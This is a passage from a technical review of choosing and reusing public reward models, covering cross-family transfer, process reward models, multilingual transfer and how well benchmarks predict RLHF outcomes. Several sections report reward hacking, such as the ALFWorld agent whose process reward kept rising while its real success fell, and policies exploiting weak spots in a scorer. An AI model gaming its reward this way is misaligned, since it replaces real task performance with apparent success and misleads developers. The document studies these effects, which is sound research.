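The case for rejecting a public reward model because its base model differs from the policy's is much weaker. Policies usually improved when trained with a reward model from another family, and the reward model's quality and the choice of prompts both seem to have mattered more than family. A shared family isn't much reassurance either, because in the clearest failure, the reward model and policy had the same pretrained base. A developer choosing between a strong reward model from another family and a mediocre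 one from the policy's own should probably try the strong one first, in a short run that also tracks skills such as coding.

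## How well do reward models transfer to new models' answers, reasoning steps and languages?

A reward model that does badly in policy-gradient training may still be good at choosing among a policy's finished answers. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can also fail with a new policy because a step's score often reflects what one particular policy could do next. Reward models often transfer to other languages, but less reliably to those with little training data.

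### Choosing among finished answers

RewardBench 2 includes the largest test of selection. For each prompt, Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy from their PPO experiment, and used each of 113 reward models to select the best one. The prompts came from seven existing tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat.

Reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average score of the answers they picked. Scores on the benchmark's factuality questions predicted the results best, and scores on its mathematics questions predicted results well in both mathematics and coding. The correlation was weaker for tasks involving precise instructions or obscure facts. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

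The three Llama-based reward models that had barely improved this policy in PPO picked answers averaging 54.7 to 56.4, compared with 48.0 to 53.8 for the nine that had worked well in PPO. Across the 14 reward models with correct labels, best-of-16 and PPO results correlate at about −0.5, but without the three Llama-based models the correlation is about +0.4. Still, a developer who chose a reward model by its best-of-16 results would have picked the one that did worst in PPO.

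Reward model errors do less harm in selection than in policy-gradient training, partly because selection can only choose among answers the policy writes. If a policy makes some mistake in 1 of 10,000 answers, at most 0.16% of the answers chosen by best-of-16 selection can contain it, however much the reward model overrates it. Policy-gradient training has no such cap. Selection also uses only the ranking of the scores, not the gaps between them, and needs no value network. Because all the candidates come from one policy, a reward model's slight bias toward its own base model's writing should mostly cancel out.

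Malik and colleagues also tried three stronger policies (Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct) but dropped them because so many of the 16 answers were correct that choosing among them made little difference. If 60% of the answers to each question are right, a perfect reward model can beat a random pick by 40 percentage points, but if 95% are right, it can gain only 5. The 0.87 correlation therefore describes selection for one fairly weak policy, and testing selection for a stronger one would require harder questions.

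### Step scores depend on who takes the next step

Human labels for every step of a solution are expensive, so developers often generate them automatically. A language model continues the solution from each step many times, and a program counts how many continuations reach the correct final answer. The label therefore measures how likely that model is to reach the correct answer from that step.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, compared several ways of turning these counts into labels. (This is a different team from the one behind the medical experiment.) Let $q$ be the share of continuations that succeed. A soft label is simply $q$. A hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Their own label lies between the two:

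$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\big(1-q+q\,e^{\eta}\big),$$

where a small $\eta$ gives nearly the soft label and a very large one gives nearly the hard label. They used $\eta = 2$ for one policy's data and $\eta = 10$ for another's. The table shows what happens if a weak model completes a step successfully once in 16 attempts and a strong model 12 times.

| Label for the same step | Weak model continues | Strong model continues |
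|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Entropy-regularized, η = 2 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Entropy-regularized, η = 10 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Hard | 1 | 1 |

A larger $\eta$ makes the label depend less on the model's ability. But if the weak model fails in all 16 attempts, every version of the label is 0, so the reward model learns to penalize a step that a stronger policy could have used.

To see how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B on solutions by two policies, Mistral-MetaMath-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. They used the reward models to choose among 64 solutions, judging each by its lowest-scoring step. The table gives the entropy-regularized version's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with the mismatched pairs in the last two rows.

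| Policy behind the reward model's data | Policy writing the solutions | One solution | Best of 64 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | Mistral-MetaMath-7B | 29.4% | 41.3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 42.8% | 53.5% | 19% |
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 51.0% | 57.0% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 66.2% | 70.4% | 12% |

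The mismatched reward models also improved accuracy, but they removed a smaller share of the errors. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the matched pairs removed 52% and 44% of the errors, while the Mistral-trained reward model removed only 21% of the stronger DeepSeek policy's errors. Some of this difference may come from the questions rather than the mismatch, because a strong policy's remaining errors are on harder problems, where all 64 solutions may be wrong. Training a matched reward model for either of the stronger policies would have settled this, but nobody did.

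An outcome reward model, which gives the whole solution one score, transferred worse. It was trained on Mistral's solutions, and with Mistral it kept improving GSM8K accuracy up to 64 samples. With DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, accuracy peaked at 89.1% with 8 samples and fell to 88.1% with 64, about the same as taking a single solution.

Zhang and colleagues also report reward hacking when a weak scorer guided the strongest policy, OpenMath2. With soft labels, accuracy rose to 69.3% at 16 samples and fell to 68.3% at 64. With hard labels, it fell from 69.7% to 68.8%, while the entropy-regularized version stayed at about 70.4%. But the declines are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the evidence that extra samples stopped helping is stronger than the evidence that they did harm. Mismatch between the scorer and the policy is also not the only possible cause, because accuracy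 fell in the same way when a 1-billion-parameter reward model trained on Mistral's solutions chose among Mistral's own.

### Searching step by step

Process reward models can also guide a solution while the policy is writing it. In beam search, the policy proposes several candidates for each step and continues only from the few that the reward model scores highest. An inaccurate score can therefore eliminate a good solution before it is finished. If the search keeps a sound path with probability 0.95 at each step, the path survives ten steps about 60% of the time, compared with about 90% at 0.99 per step.

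*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-N with beam search and diverse verifier tree search, which runs several separate beam searches to keep the solutions varied. It used public process reward models that had mostly been trained on other policies' solutions, because training a new one for every policy is expensive.

Whether search was worthwhile depended on the reward model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, search guided by the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow reward models did worse on MATH500 than majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no reward model. With those reward models, best-of-N usually beat search. With the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math reward models, search beat best-of-N and kept improving as the compute budget grew.

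This result also bears on the same-lineage rule. The RLHFlow reward models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the checkpoint also used as the policy, but were trained on solutions by Mistral and DeepSeek models. The successful reward models were built on Qwen. Sharing a checkpoint with the policy was therefore not enough for success, though lineage may still matter, since the Qwen-based models may have been better reward models overall.

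The best method also changed with the policy. The table covers the Qwen2.5 Instruct policies on MATH500. A problem is "easy" if the policy solves it in at least half of its attempts and "hard" if the policy solves it in less than a tenth of them.

| Policy size | One solution | Majority vote | Best strategy | Best method: easy problems | Best method: hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% | Best-of-N | Beam search |
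| 1.5 billion | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% | Best-of-N | Beam search |
| 3 billion | 64.0% | 77.0% | 87.6% | Best-of-N | Beam search |
| 7 billion | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% | Diverse tree search | Beam search |
| 14 billion | 80.2% | 85.6% | 91.0% | Diverse tree search | Beam search |
| 32 billion | 82.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% | Diverse tree search | Beam search |
| 72 billion | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

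The smallest policy gained 29 points over majority voting, while the largest gained fewer than 5. Liu and colleagues suggest that small policies need help with each step, while large ones reason well enough to be judged at the end. The figures for the best strategy are probably higher than ordinary use would achieve, because choosing that strategy requires knowing which answers are correct. They also depend on the reward model. The 7-billion-parameter policy reached 91.0% with a 72-billion-parameter reward model but 88.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

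Reward models can also pass on a tendency toward longer or shorter answers from the policies that wrote their training data. The two RLHFlow reward models differ mainly in whether they were trained on solutions from DeepSeek, which averaged 333 tokens, or from Mistral, which averaged 237. When Liu and colleagues used each reward model to guide the same policy with the same search budget, the policy wrote nearly twice as many tokens with the DeepSeek-trained model as with the Mistral-trained one. In one example, the Mistral-trained model gave high scores to short, wrong solutions.

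Combining Skywork-PRM-7B's scores with voting recovered most of the accuracy lost by relying on the scores alone. Taking the solution whose weakest step scored highest gave 83.0% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for majority voting. Choosing the final answer whose solutions had the highest total score gave 86.6%. The Qwen2.5-Math reward model of the same size did about equally well with both scoring methods.

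### From mathematics to code and tools

A reward model may also have to judge a different kind of task from the one it was trained on. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained one process reward model on mathematics and another on code, both from Qwen2.5-72B, and used each to choose among programs written by three policies. The figures are averages over four coding benchmarks, with eight programs per problem for the first two policies and four for the third.

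| Policy | One program | Majority vote | Mathematics-trained scorer | Code-trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics-trained scorer did at least as well for all three policies. This is good evidence that skill at judging reasoning can carry over to code, though the two training sets came from different sources and may have differed in quality. The 72-billion-parameter base model had probably already learned a lot about code.

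Code reward models also seem to transfer between programming languages. *Themis* (2026) found that those trained on Python transferred better to other dynamically typed languages, and those trained on Java to statically typed ones. The differences were small, and training on all the languages gave the best results.

Transfer to tool use has been much harder. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has 984 test cases built from four benchmarks of AI agents, which are language models that act through external software. Each case gives the history of a task and two possible next actions, one correct and one plausible but wrong, so guessing scores 50%. Three reward models for mathematics scored 50.8%, 50.9% and 52.8% on average, and one for web browsing scored 49.2%.

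These decisions are different because scoring them correctly requires accounting for the environment's rules as well as the user's request. In one test case, a user asks an agent to copy some files into a folder. The wrong action calls the copy command with full file paths, which looks sensible, but in this environment the command accepts only files in the current directory, so the agent has to change directory first.

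Training on the wrong subject is only part of the reason for the poor results. The scorers had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and general language models of that size did little better. Qwen3-8B scored 53.7% and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct scored 44.8%. Chen and colleagues used a base model about ten times as large, which could partly explain the contrast with their coding results.

Training on tool use helped, but only one of three methods transferred to tools missing from the training data. Li and colleagues trained three scorers from Qwen3-4B on examples from two of the four benchmarks. On the other two, the untrained model averaged 64.9%. Training it to imitate correct choices lowered the average to 51.6%, or 56.0% if it also imitated written reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 79.0%.

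When Li and colleagues used various reward models to choose among eight candidates, those with higher benchmark scores generally improved the agent's performance more. Models that scored below 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did without search.

### An agent that outran its own scorer

A process reward model can become unreliable even for the policy it was built to score. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained an agent to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game with goals such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent and the reward model both started from Llama 3.2 3B, and the reward model learned from the agent's own attempts.

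With a scorer trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, from 82% to 70%, while the process reward kept rising. Choudhury also trained several scorers on different parts of the data, hoping that their scores would diverge when the agent started to exploit one of them, but the scores all rose together. The scorer wasn't a reused public reward model, so the result doesn't measure the harm from reusing one.

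Choudhury's main remedy was to train a new scorer on the latest agent's attempts, then continue training the agent. Over three rounds, the agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%.

The older scorers remained useful for selecting actions. The first scorer had learned only from the original agent, but using it to choose among 16 candidate actions at each turn raised that agent's success rate by 3.0 points and the next agent's by 10.4 points, from 73.9% to 84.3%. The improved agent may have proposed better actions to choose from. The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain with 134 test games, but they fit the general pattern that selection is less demanding of a reward model than training is.

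### Moving to another language

Most preference data is in English, so a developer working in Turkish or Vietnamese may have to use an English reward model. In an early test of this approach, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024, *Reuse Your Rewards*) trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them to improve policies that wrote in another. They tested summarization in six languages and open-ended conversation in three. Within each task, the reward models and policies shared a multilingual base model, so the experiment did not test transfer between model families.

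For some language pairs, native or advanced speakers compared the improved policy's answers with the original policy's. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement, and the best results were above 70%. Each win rate has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points, because there were only 100 comparisons per pair for best-of-N and 250 for reinforcement learning. For summarization, best-of-N had an average win rate of 58.8% across all 30 cross-language pairs, as scored by an AI judge. Training a new reward model on ratings translated into the policy's language did slightly worse, at 57.5%.

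In some cases, a reward model trained in another language worked better than one trained in the policy's own. Wu and colleagues suspect the mismatch reduced reward hacking. A Spanish reward model might overrate certain Spanish words, which a Spanish policy can easily use more often. The words an English reward model overrates are mostly English, so the same policy has little opportunity to exploit them.

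Their direct evidence for this explanation is weak. Simple word counts predicted a reward model's scores only slightly better when it scored its own language ($R^2$ of 0.65 against 0.63). There is stronger evidence for the practical finding that English was usually among the best source languages, and that a source that worked well for one target language tended to work well for others.

The later paper *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) also found that English reward models transfer well, scoring higher on average than ones trained in the target language. However, *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on languages with plentiful data were often unreliable on Indic languages with little data. The earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues largely left out such languages, since all six languages it covered had enough human ratings to train a reward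 model.

Training a judge in another language seems better than not training it at all. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained AI judges separately on English, Spanish and Basque. Each judge did best in the language it was trained on, but judges trained in a different language consistently beat untrained ones. Training on more languages can help further. In *mR3*, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) trained judges on 72 languages, and these judges outperformed GPT-OSS-120B, a model up to nine times as large, on multilingual benchmarks. Human annotators also preferred the new judges' reasoning, even in some languages absent from the training data.

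Current public reward models may already be good enough for many languages. *CroCo* (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which Chang and colleagues used for Rufus-Air, on a benchmark in 23 languages besides English, and the model beat the benchmark's original baselines. But the benchmark's prompts and answers are translated. A policy writing directly in Hindi or Turkish may make grammatical or cultural mistakes that translations rarely contain, so a developer should also test the reward model on the policy's own answers in that language.

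## Can public benchmarks show which reward model suits a policy?

A developer choosing a public reward model will probably start with its benchmark score, which measures how often it picks the better answer from a fixed collection, mostly written by language models other than the policy. The score is useful for rejecting weak reward models and for choosing one for best-of-N sampling. It is much less useful for choosing among good reward models for policy-gradient training, because the same reward model can have greatly different effects on different policies and its score doesn't take the policy into account.

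### How the benchmarks work

The Allen Institute for AI released RewardBench in 2024. Each of its 2,985 prompts comes with a chosen and a rejected answer, and a reward model is right on a prompt if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing scores 50%. The prompts cover ordinary chat, trickier chat questions, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench, from the same year, draws on the same pool of prompts but varies the style and length of the answers to catch reward models that favour long or heavily formatted text.

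*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts 3,197 prompts from real users into 49 scenarios, 37 about helpfulness and 12 about harmlessness. Fourteen language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4 rated them. Besides pairs of answers, RMB contains lists in which the reward model must score one winning answer above every losing one. Among the top ten reward models, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57, so the models that judged helpfulness best tended to judge harmlessness worse, which an overall score can hide.

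*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with two parts. The human-preference part has 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 answers sampled from a single model, and automatic checks decide which are correct. Judging these answers is close to what a reward model does in training, where it also has to tell apart many answers from the same policy.

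RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, so reward models are less likely to have seen them. The table includes the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the ranking published with the benchmark.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must do | Leader's score |
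|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Notice invented facts and other basic errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Check a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Find the correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Prefer a suitable response to a potentially harmful request | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Prefer an answer that stays on the question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Treat equally correct answers alike | 81.2 |

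In the first five domains of RewardBench 2, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The reward model passes only if it scores the right answer highest, so random guessing would score 25%. On average, reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

Ties works differently because its questions have several right answers. If the prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, red and green are equally good. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose all the rainbow colors score between 4.5 and 5.0 and all other colors score below 3.0. The gap is at least 1.5 and the spread is 0.5, so the reward model passes both tests. If it gave red 9.0 and left the other scores unchanged, it would still pass the first test,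 but a policy trained with it would gain more reward by always answering "red" than by just avoiding wrong answers.

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so a prompt about precise instructions counts about three times as much as one about focus. If each domain is treated as simple accuracy, a typical high score has a standard error of slightly over 1 point from the choice of prompts alone, so small differences in rank mean little. Skywork's model led the published ranking with 84.1, followed by two judges from the company Contextual AI with 82.1 and 80.5. The models in places 8 to 15 all scored between 75.3 and 76.7.

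The choice of benchmark can also reverse a ranking. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored higher than the smaller Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench 2 (75.8 against 73.1), but lower on RMB (60.2 against 69.3) and on the correctness part of PPE (56 against 61).

### When benchmarks agree and are all wrong

Malik and colleagues scored the 17 reward models from their PPO experiment on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE. The correlations between the benchmarks ranged from 0.89 to 0.98. This shows that the benchmarks measure much the same thing, but not that they are sound.

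The same experiment can also be used to check whether this matters for training. The table shows the correlation, calculated from the published figures, between each benchmark's scores and the trained policies' results.

| Benchmark | All 17 reward models | Without the three trained on flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 |
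| PPE, correctness | 0.78 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.89 | −0.29 |

Among the 14 reward models of the kind a developer might consider, higher benchmark scores went with worse policies on all five measures. Every benchmark seems to predict training well when all 17 models are included, but only because the other three are flipped-label controls, which score badly on everything.

The negative correlations come mainly from the three Llama-based reward models that barely improved the policy. The exact figures are tentative because they come from one policy and a few reward models. But none of the benchmarks detected that failure, whatever its cause, so checking a second or third benchmark would not have helped. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than download the model itself, but people who reuse public reward models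 usually can't do that.

### Predicting what people will prefer

Unlike most studies, Frick and colleagues asked people to judge the trained policies. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer that each reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and another drawn at random from the ranking became the rejected one. The researchers trained on these pairs with DPO and put the nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes in six days.

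The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, had a rating of 1216, and the worst, trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, had 1172. On the usual Elo scale, the best would beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons. The untrained policy had a rating of 1178, slightly above four of the nine trained ones, though the margins of error overlap. Training with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine reward models, therefore did not measurably improve this policy.

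RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings. Accuracy on PPE's human-preference pairs was the best predictor, with a correlation of about 0.77. How well a reward model reproduced the overall ranking of 20 chatbots was almost unrelated to the ratings. A benchmark seems to predict the ratings better when it tests how well a reward model judges individual answers, because a model can misjudge many of them and still rank chatbots correctly on average.

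A reward model's score on its weakest category of prompts also predicted the ratings better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 for accuracy. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. That is plausible, and it gives anyone reusing a reward model a reason to check its lowest category score as well as its average.

These correlations are uncertain. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures, so the highest correlations are probably partly due to luck. The negative result for RewardBench is also weak evidence, because all nine reward models were chosen for scoring well on it, which leaves little variation in their scores. The test also has more in common with best-of-N sampling than with PPO, because it used DPO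 on a fixed set of answers. Each reward model only had to rank what the original policy wrote, not score the answers of a policy that was learning to exploit it.

Zhou and colleagues tested RMB only with best-of-N, letting reward models choose among five answers. They left out reinforcement learning because it was slow and unstable. RMB scores generally correlated positively with the quality of the chosen answers, and scores on RMB's lists predicted that quality better than scores on its pairs. RewardBench scores predicted it poorly.

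Wen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), had already found that equally accurate reward models could produce policies of quite different quality.

### A benchmark matched to the task

A narrower benchmark can do better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark built from 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, each in a language of that culture. It covers everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language such as idioms. As in RewardBench 2, the reward model must pick the one suitable answer out of four.

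The team used GRPO and multilingual prompts to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy from the PPO experiment, with each of 17 reward models. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results on cultural tests, while their scores on M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench, explained less than 10%.

This shows that a benchmark can predict the results of policy-gradient training when its questions resemble the task, but the experiment may overstate how well, for two reasons. GPT-4o helped to write or translate many of CARB's prompts and also graded the trained policies on two of the three cultural tests, so the benchmark and the test results may both reflect GPT-4o's preferences. The 17 reward models also differed in base model, training data and benchmark score, which makes prediction easier. Because the experiment used only one starting policy,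 it can't show whether the same ranking would hold for another.

### An accuracy measure that depends on the policy

Shang and colleagues tried to account for the policy when measuring reward models. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair as a failure, but in their analysis, overrating an answer usually does little harm if the answer still scores below the policy's average.

Their harm-aware accuracy forgives such mistakes. For a set $S$ of prompts $x$, each with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it is

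$$\mathrm{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in S}\mathbb{1}\Big[\,r(x,y^-) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\big\}\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of the policy's answers to the prompt. Without $\bar V(x)$, the formula is ordinary accuracy. If there are several rejected answers, the formula uses the highest-scoring one.

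Suppose a reward model gives the preferred answer 1 point and the rejected answer 2 points. The mistake counts if the policy's answers average 1.5 points, but not if they average 3. The same reward model can therefore have different harm-aware accuracies for two policies, so no public leaderboard can list the figure in advance. To estimate $\bar V(x)$, a developer has to sample answers from the policy and score them. Shang and colleagues used ten per prompt, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

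The definition has a weakness when the policy is much better than the models that wrote the test answers. The reward model may then score both answers in nearly every pair below the policy's average, and it passes regardless of how it ranks them. With a weak policy, few pairs pass this way. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without any post-training, harm-aware accuracy was almost identical to ordinary accuracy for all the reward models, so it added little information.

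### Thirteen reward models and four policies

Shang and colleagues tested the measure in their trial of 13 public reward models on four small policies. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and ArmoRM supplied both the gold reward and the labels used to measure accuracy.

The table compares three ways of choosing a reward model, using figures calculated from the published results. The correlations measure how closely the ranking by accuracy matches the ranking by gain in gold reward. The last three columns show how much of the best available gain a developer would have lost by choosing the reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, ordinary accuracy or harm-aware accuracy.

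| Policy | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, RewardBench 2 | Loss, ordinary accuracy | Loss, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 36% | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | 21% | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 24% | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Selecting by harm-aware accuracy identified the best reward model for both Llama policies, but for the OLMo policy it led to a worse choice than selecting by ordinary accuracy. Harm-aware accuracy seems a modest improvement, though with only 13 reward models, none of the correlations can be reliably distinguished from zero. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

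The column for choosing by benchmark score is the most discouraging. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest RewardBench 2 score of the 13, came between tenth and twelfth for every policy. ArmoRM's scoring probably doesn't explain this by itself, because the Skywork model also came near the bottom when a GPT model compared the trained Llama and OLMo policies with the originals. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench 2 score, led to the highest win rate for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 76.9% against 67.7% for the Skywork model. Each win rate comes from a single training run, and a GPT judge may have weaknesses, such as a bias toward long answers.

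InternLM2-1.8B-Reward was the best of the 13 reward models for the OLMo policy, raising the gold reward by 0.28. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it lowered the gold reward by 1.95, and the trained policy won less than 1% of comparisons with the original. It also badly damaged the Qwen policy. Yet its ordinary accuracy was 82.8%, about the same as the 82.6% of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, which improved all four policies. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict the Llama policy's collapse either, since the two reward models scored 85.0% and 85.2% for that policy.

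The prompts used to measure accuracy made a large difference. When Shang and colleagues used RewardBench 2's prompts instead, accuracy correlated negatively with training results, and the losses from choosing a reward model by accuracy were high. ArmoRM supplied the labels in both cases, so the difference must come from the prompts and answers. A developer should therefore test reward models on prompts like those planned for training.

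The choice of gold standard also affects the ranking. With ArmoRM as the gold standard, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was the best reward model for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top five were all smaller or sibling Skywork models. The results varied a good deal between runs, but reward models from the same developer probably score responses similarly. Testing candidates against a related model may therefore only measure that similarity.

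### Forecasting the change instead of the ranking

A paper from November 2026 asks a different question: if a developer changes the reward model, how will the policy's behaviour change? Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, found that samples from the current policy can answer much of this before training starts. (This is a different team from the one behind Nemotron-Cascade.)

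Take some measurable feature $f$ of an answer, such as its length or its number of list items. Suppose a small training step multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For small $\eta$, the multiplier is about $1+\eta r$, and the new average of the feature is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(1+\eta r)]}{\mathbb{E}[1+\eta r]} \approx \mathbb{E}[f] + \eta\operatorname{Cov}(f,r).$$

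The feature becomes more common if answers that have more of it also get higher scores. Replacing one reward model with another changes the feature by an amount that depends on the difference in scores, $\Delta r = r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}$:

$$\Delta(\text{feature}) \approx \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}_x(f,\Delta r)\big].$$

The covariance is computed over the policy's answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. The constant $\kappa$ reflects how far training goes and has to be estimated from earlier runs, but a developer can predict the direction of the change without it, using only a sample of answers and both reward models' scores for them.

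To test the forecast, Wang and colleagues took six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy partway through training. They retrained its reward model to reward headers, list markers, closing summaries or lists of resources more or less, in eight combinations. They fixed their forecasts before starting the 54 runs. In two of the combinations, the policy's answers grew until many hit the length limit, so the researchers excluded both combinations under a rule set in advance. For the other six, the forecast gave the right direction for all 20 changes it predicted consistently across the six policies. It also explained 82% of the variation in headers, list markers and length after 200 steps.

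A simpler method predicted the policy's response from how much each reward model's score dropped when a feature was deleted from an answer. It did worse, explaining only 50% of the variation overall and 7% for length. Longer answers often contain more headers, so a reward model that gives headers more weight also rewards length indirectly. Measuring each preference separately misses this effect.

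Developers more often replace a reward model than edit one, so the team also switched the policy to three better reward models, one of them based on Llama instead of Qwen. With the constant from the earlier runs, the forecast correctly predicted all seven consistent directions and explained 66% of the variation. These results are the most relevant to borrowing a reward model, but they come from only three replacements and one small policy.

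### How long the forecast lasts

The same formula can use quality as the feature. The covariance between the reward model's scores and the gold reward then predicts how quickly the policy will really improve at first. It can be written as

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\text{gold}, r) = \rho\,\sigma_{\text{gold}}\,\sigma_r,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards over the policy's answers to one prompt, and $\sigma_{\text{gold}}$ and $\sigma_r$ are their standard deviations. A reward model teaches quickly if it is right about this policy's answers (high $\rho$) and spreads its scores widely (high $\sigma_r$). This fits the earlier finding by Razin and colleagues that accuracy and reward variance together predicted gains better than either alone.

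It may also help explain why the best reward model can change with the training algorithm. Suppose one reward model has $\rho = 0.6$ and $\sigma_r = 0.5$, and another has $\rho = 0.4$ and $\sigma_r = 1$. With RLOO, the second starts faster because its product $\rho\sigma_r$ is larger (0.4 versus 0.3). Standard GRPO divides out the spread $\sigma_r$, so the first starts faster because its $\rho$ is higher.

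Wang and colleagues used covariances of this kind to rank their six edits by predicted effect on gold reward and on the gap between proxy and gold reward. For steps 20 to 30, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.89 for gold reward and 0.94 for the gap. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation for the gap had fallen to −0.77. Six edits is a small sample, but the correlation was also negative when the team equalized the spread of the scores (−0.60) and when it used GRPO (−0.83).

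The forecast did better on the three real replacements, ranking them correctly early on, and their order was the same at step 200. The reason for the difference is still uncertain. In the reversed cases, the policy had moved furthest from its starting point, especially when the new reward model rewarded headers less than the old one. Its answers had changed, so covariances measured on its original answers no longer described what training rewarded. Measuring them again at a later checkpoint revealed some of these changes, but nobody can yet predict them from the start.

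### What to check before training

Someone choosing a public reward model can start by measuring each candidate's accuracy on the policy's own answers. They sample pairs of answers to the intended training prompts, have people or a trusted judge label the better answer in each pair, and count how often each candidate agrees. With 500 pairs and an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is about 2 points, which is small enough to reveal a gap of about 7 points but not to separate close competitors. Given the results from Chatbot Arena, accuracy on the weakest category of prompts is also worth checking.

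Razin and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on other models' answers can't replace a check of its accuracy on the policy's own answers, but that even the latter predicts training gains poorly by itself. The large trial by Shang and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because its pairs contained other models' answers and only the threshold $\bar V(x)$ came from the policy. Checking accuracy on the policy's own answers is therefore more useful for rejecting a reward model than for choosing the best one.

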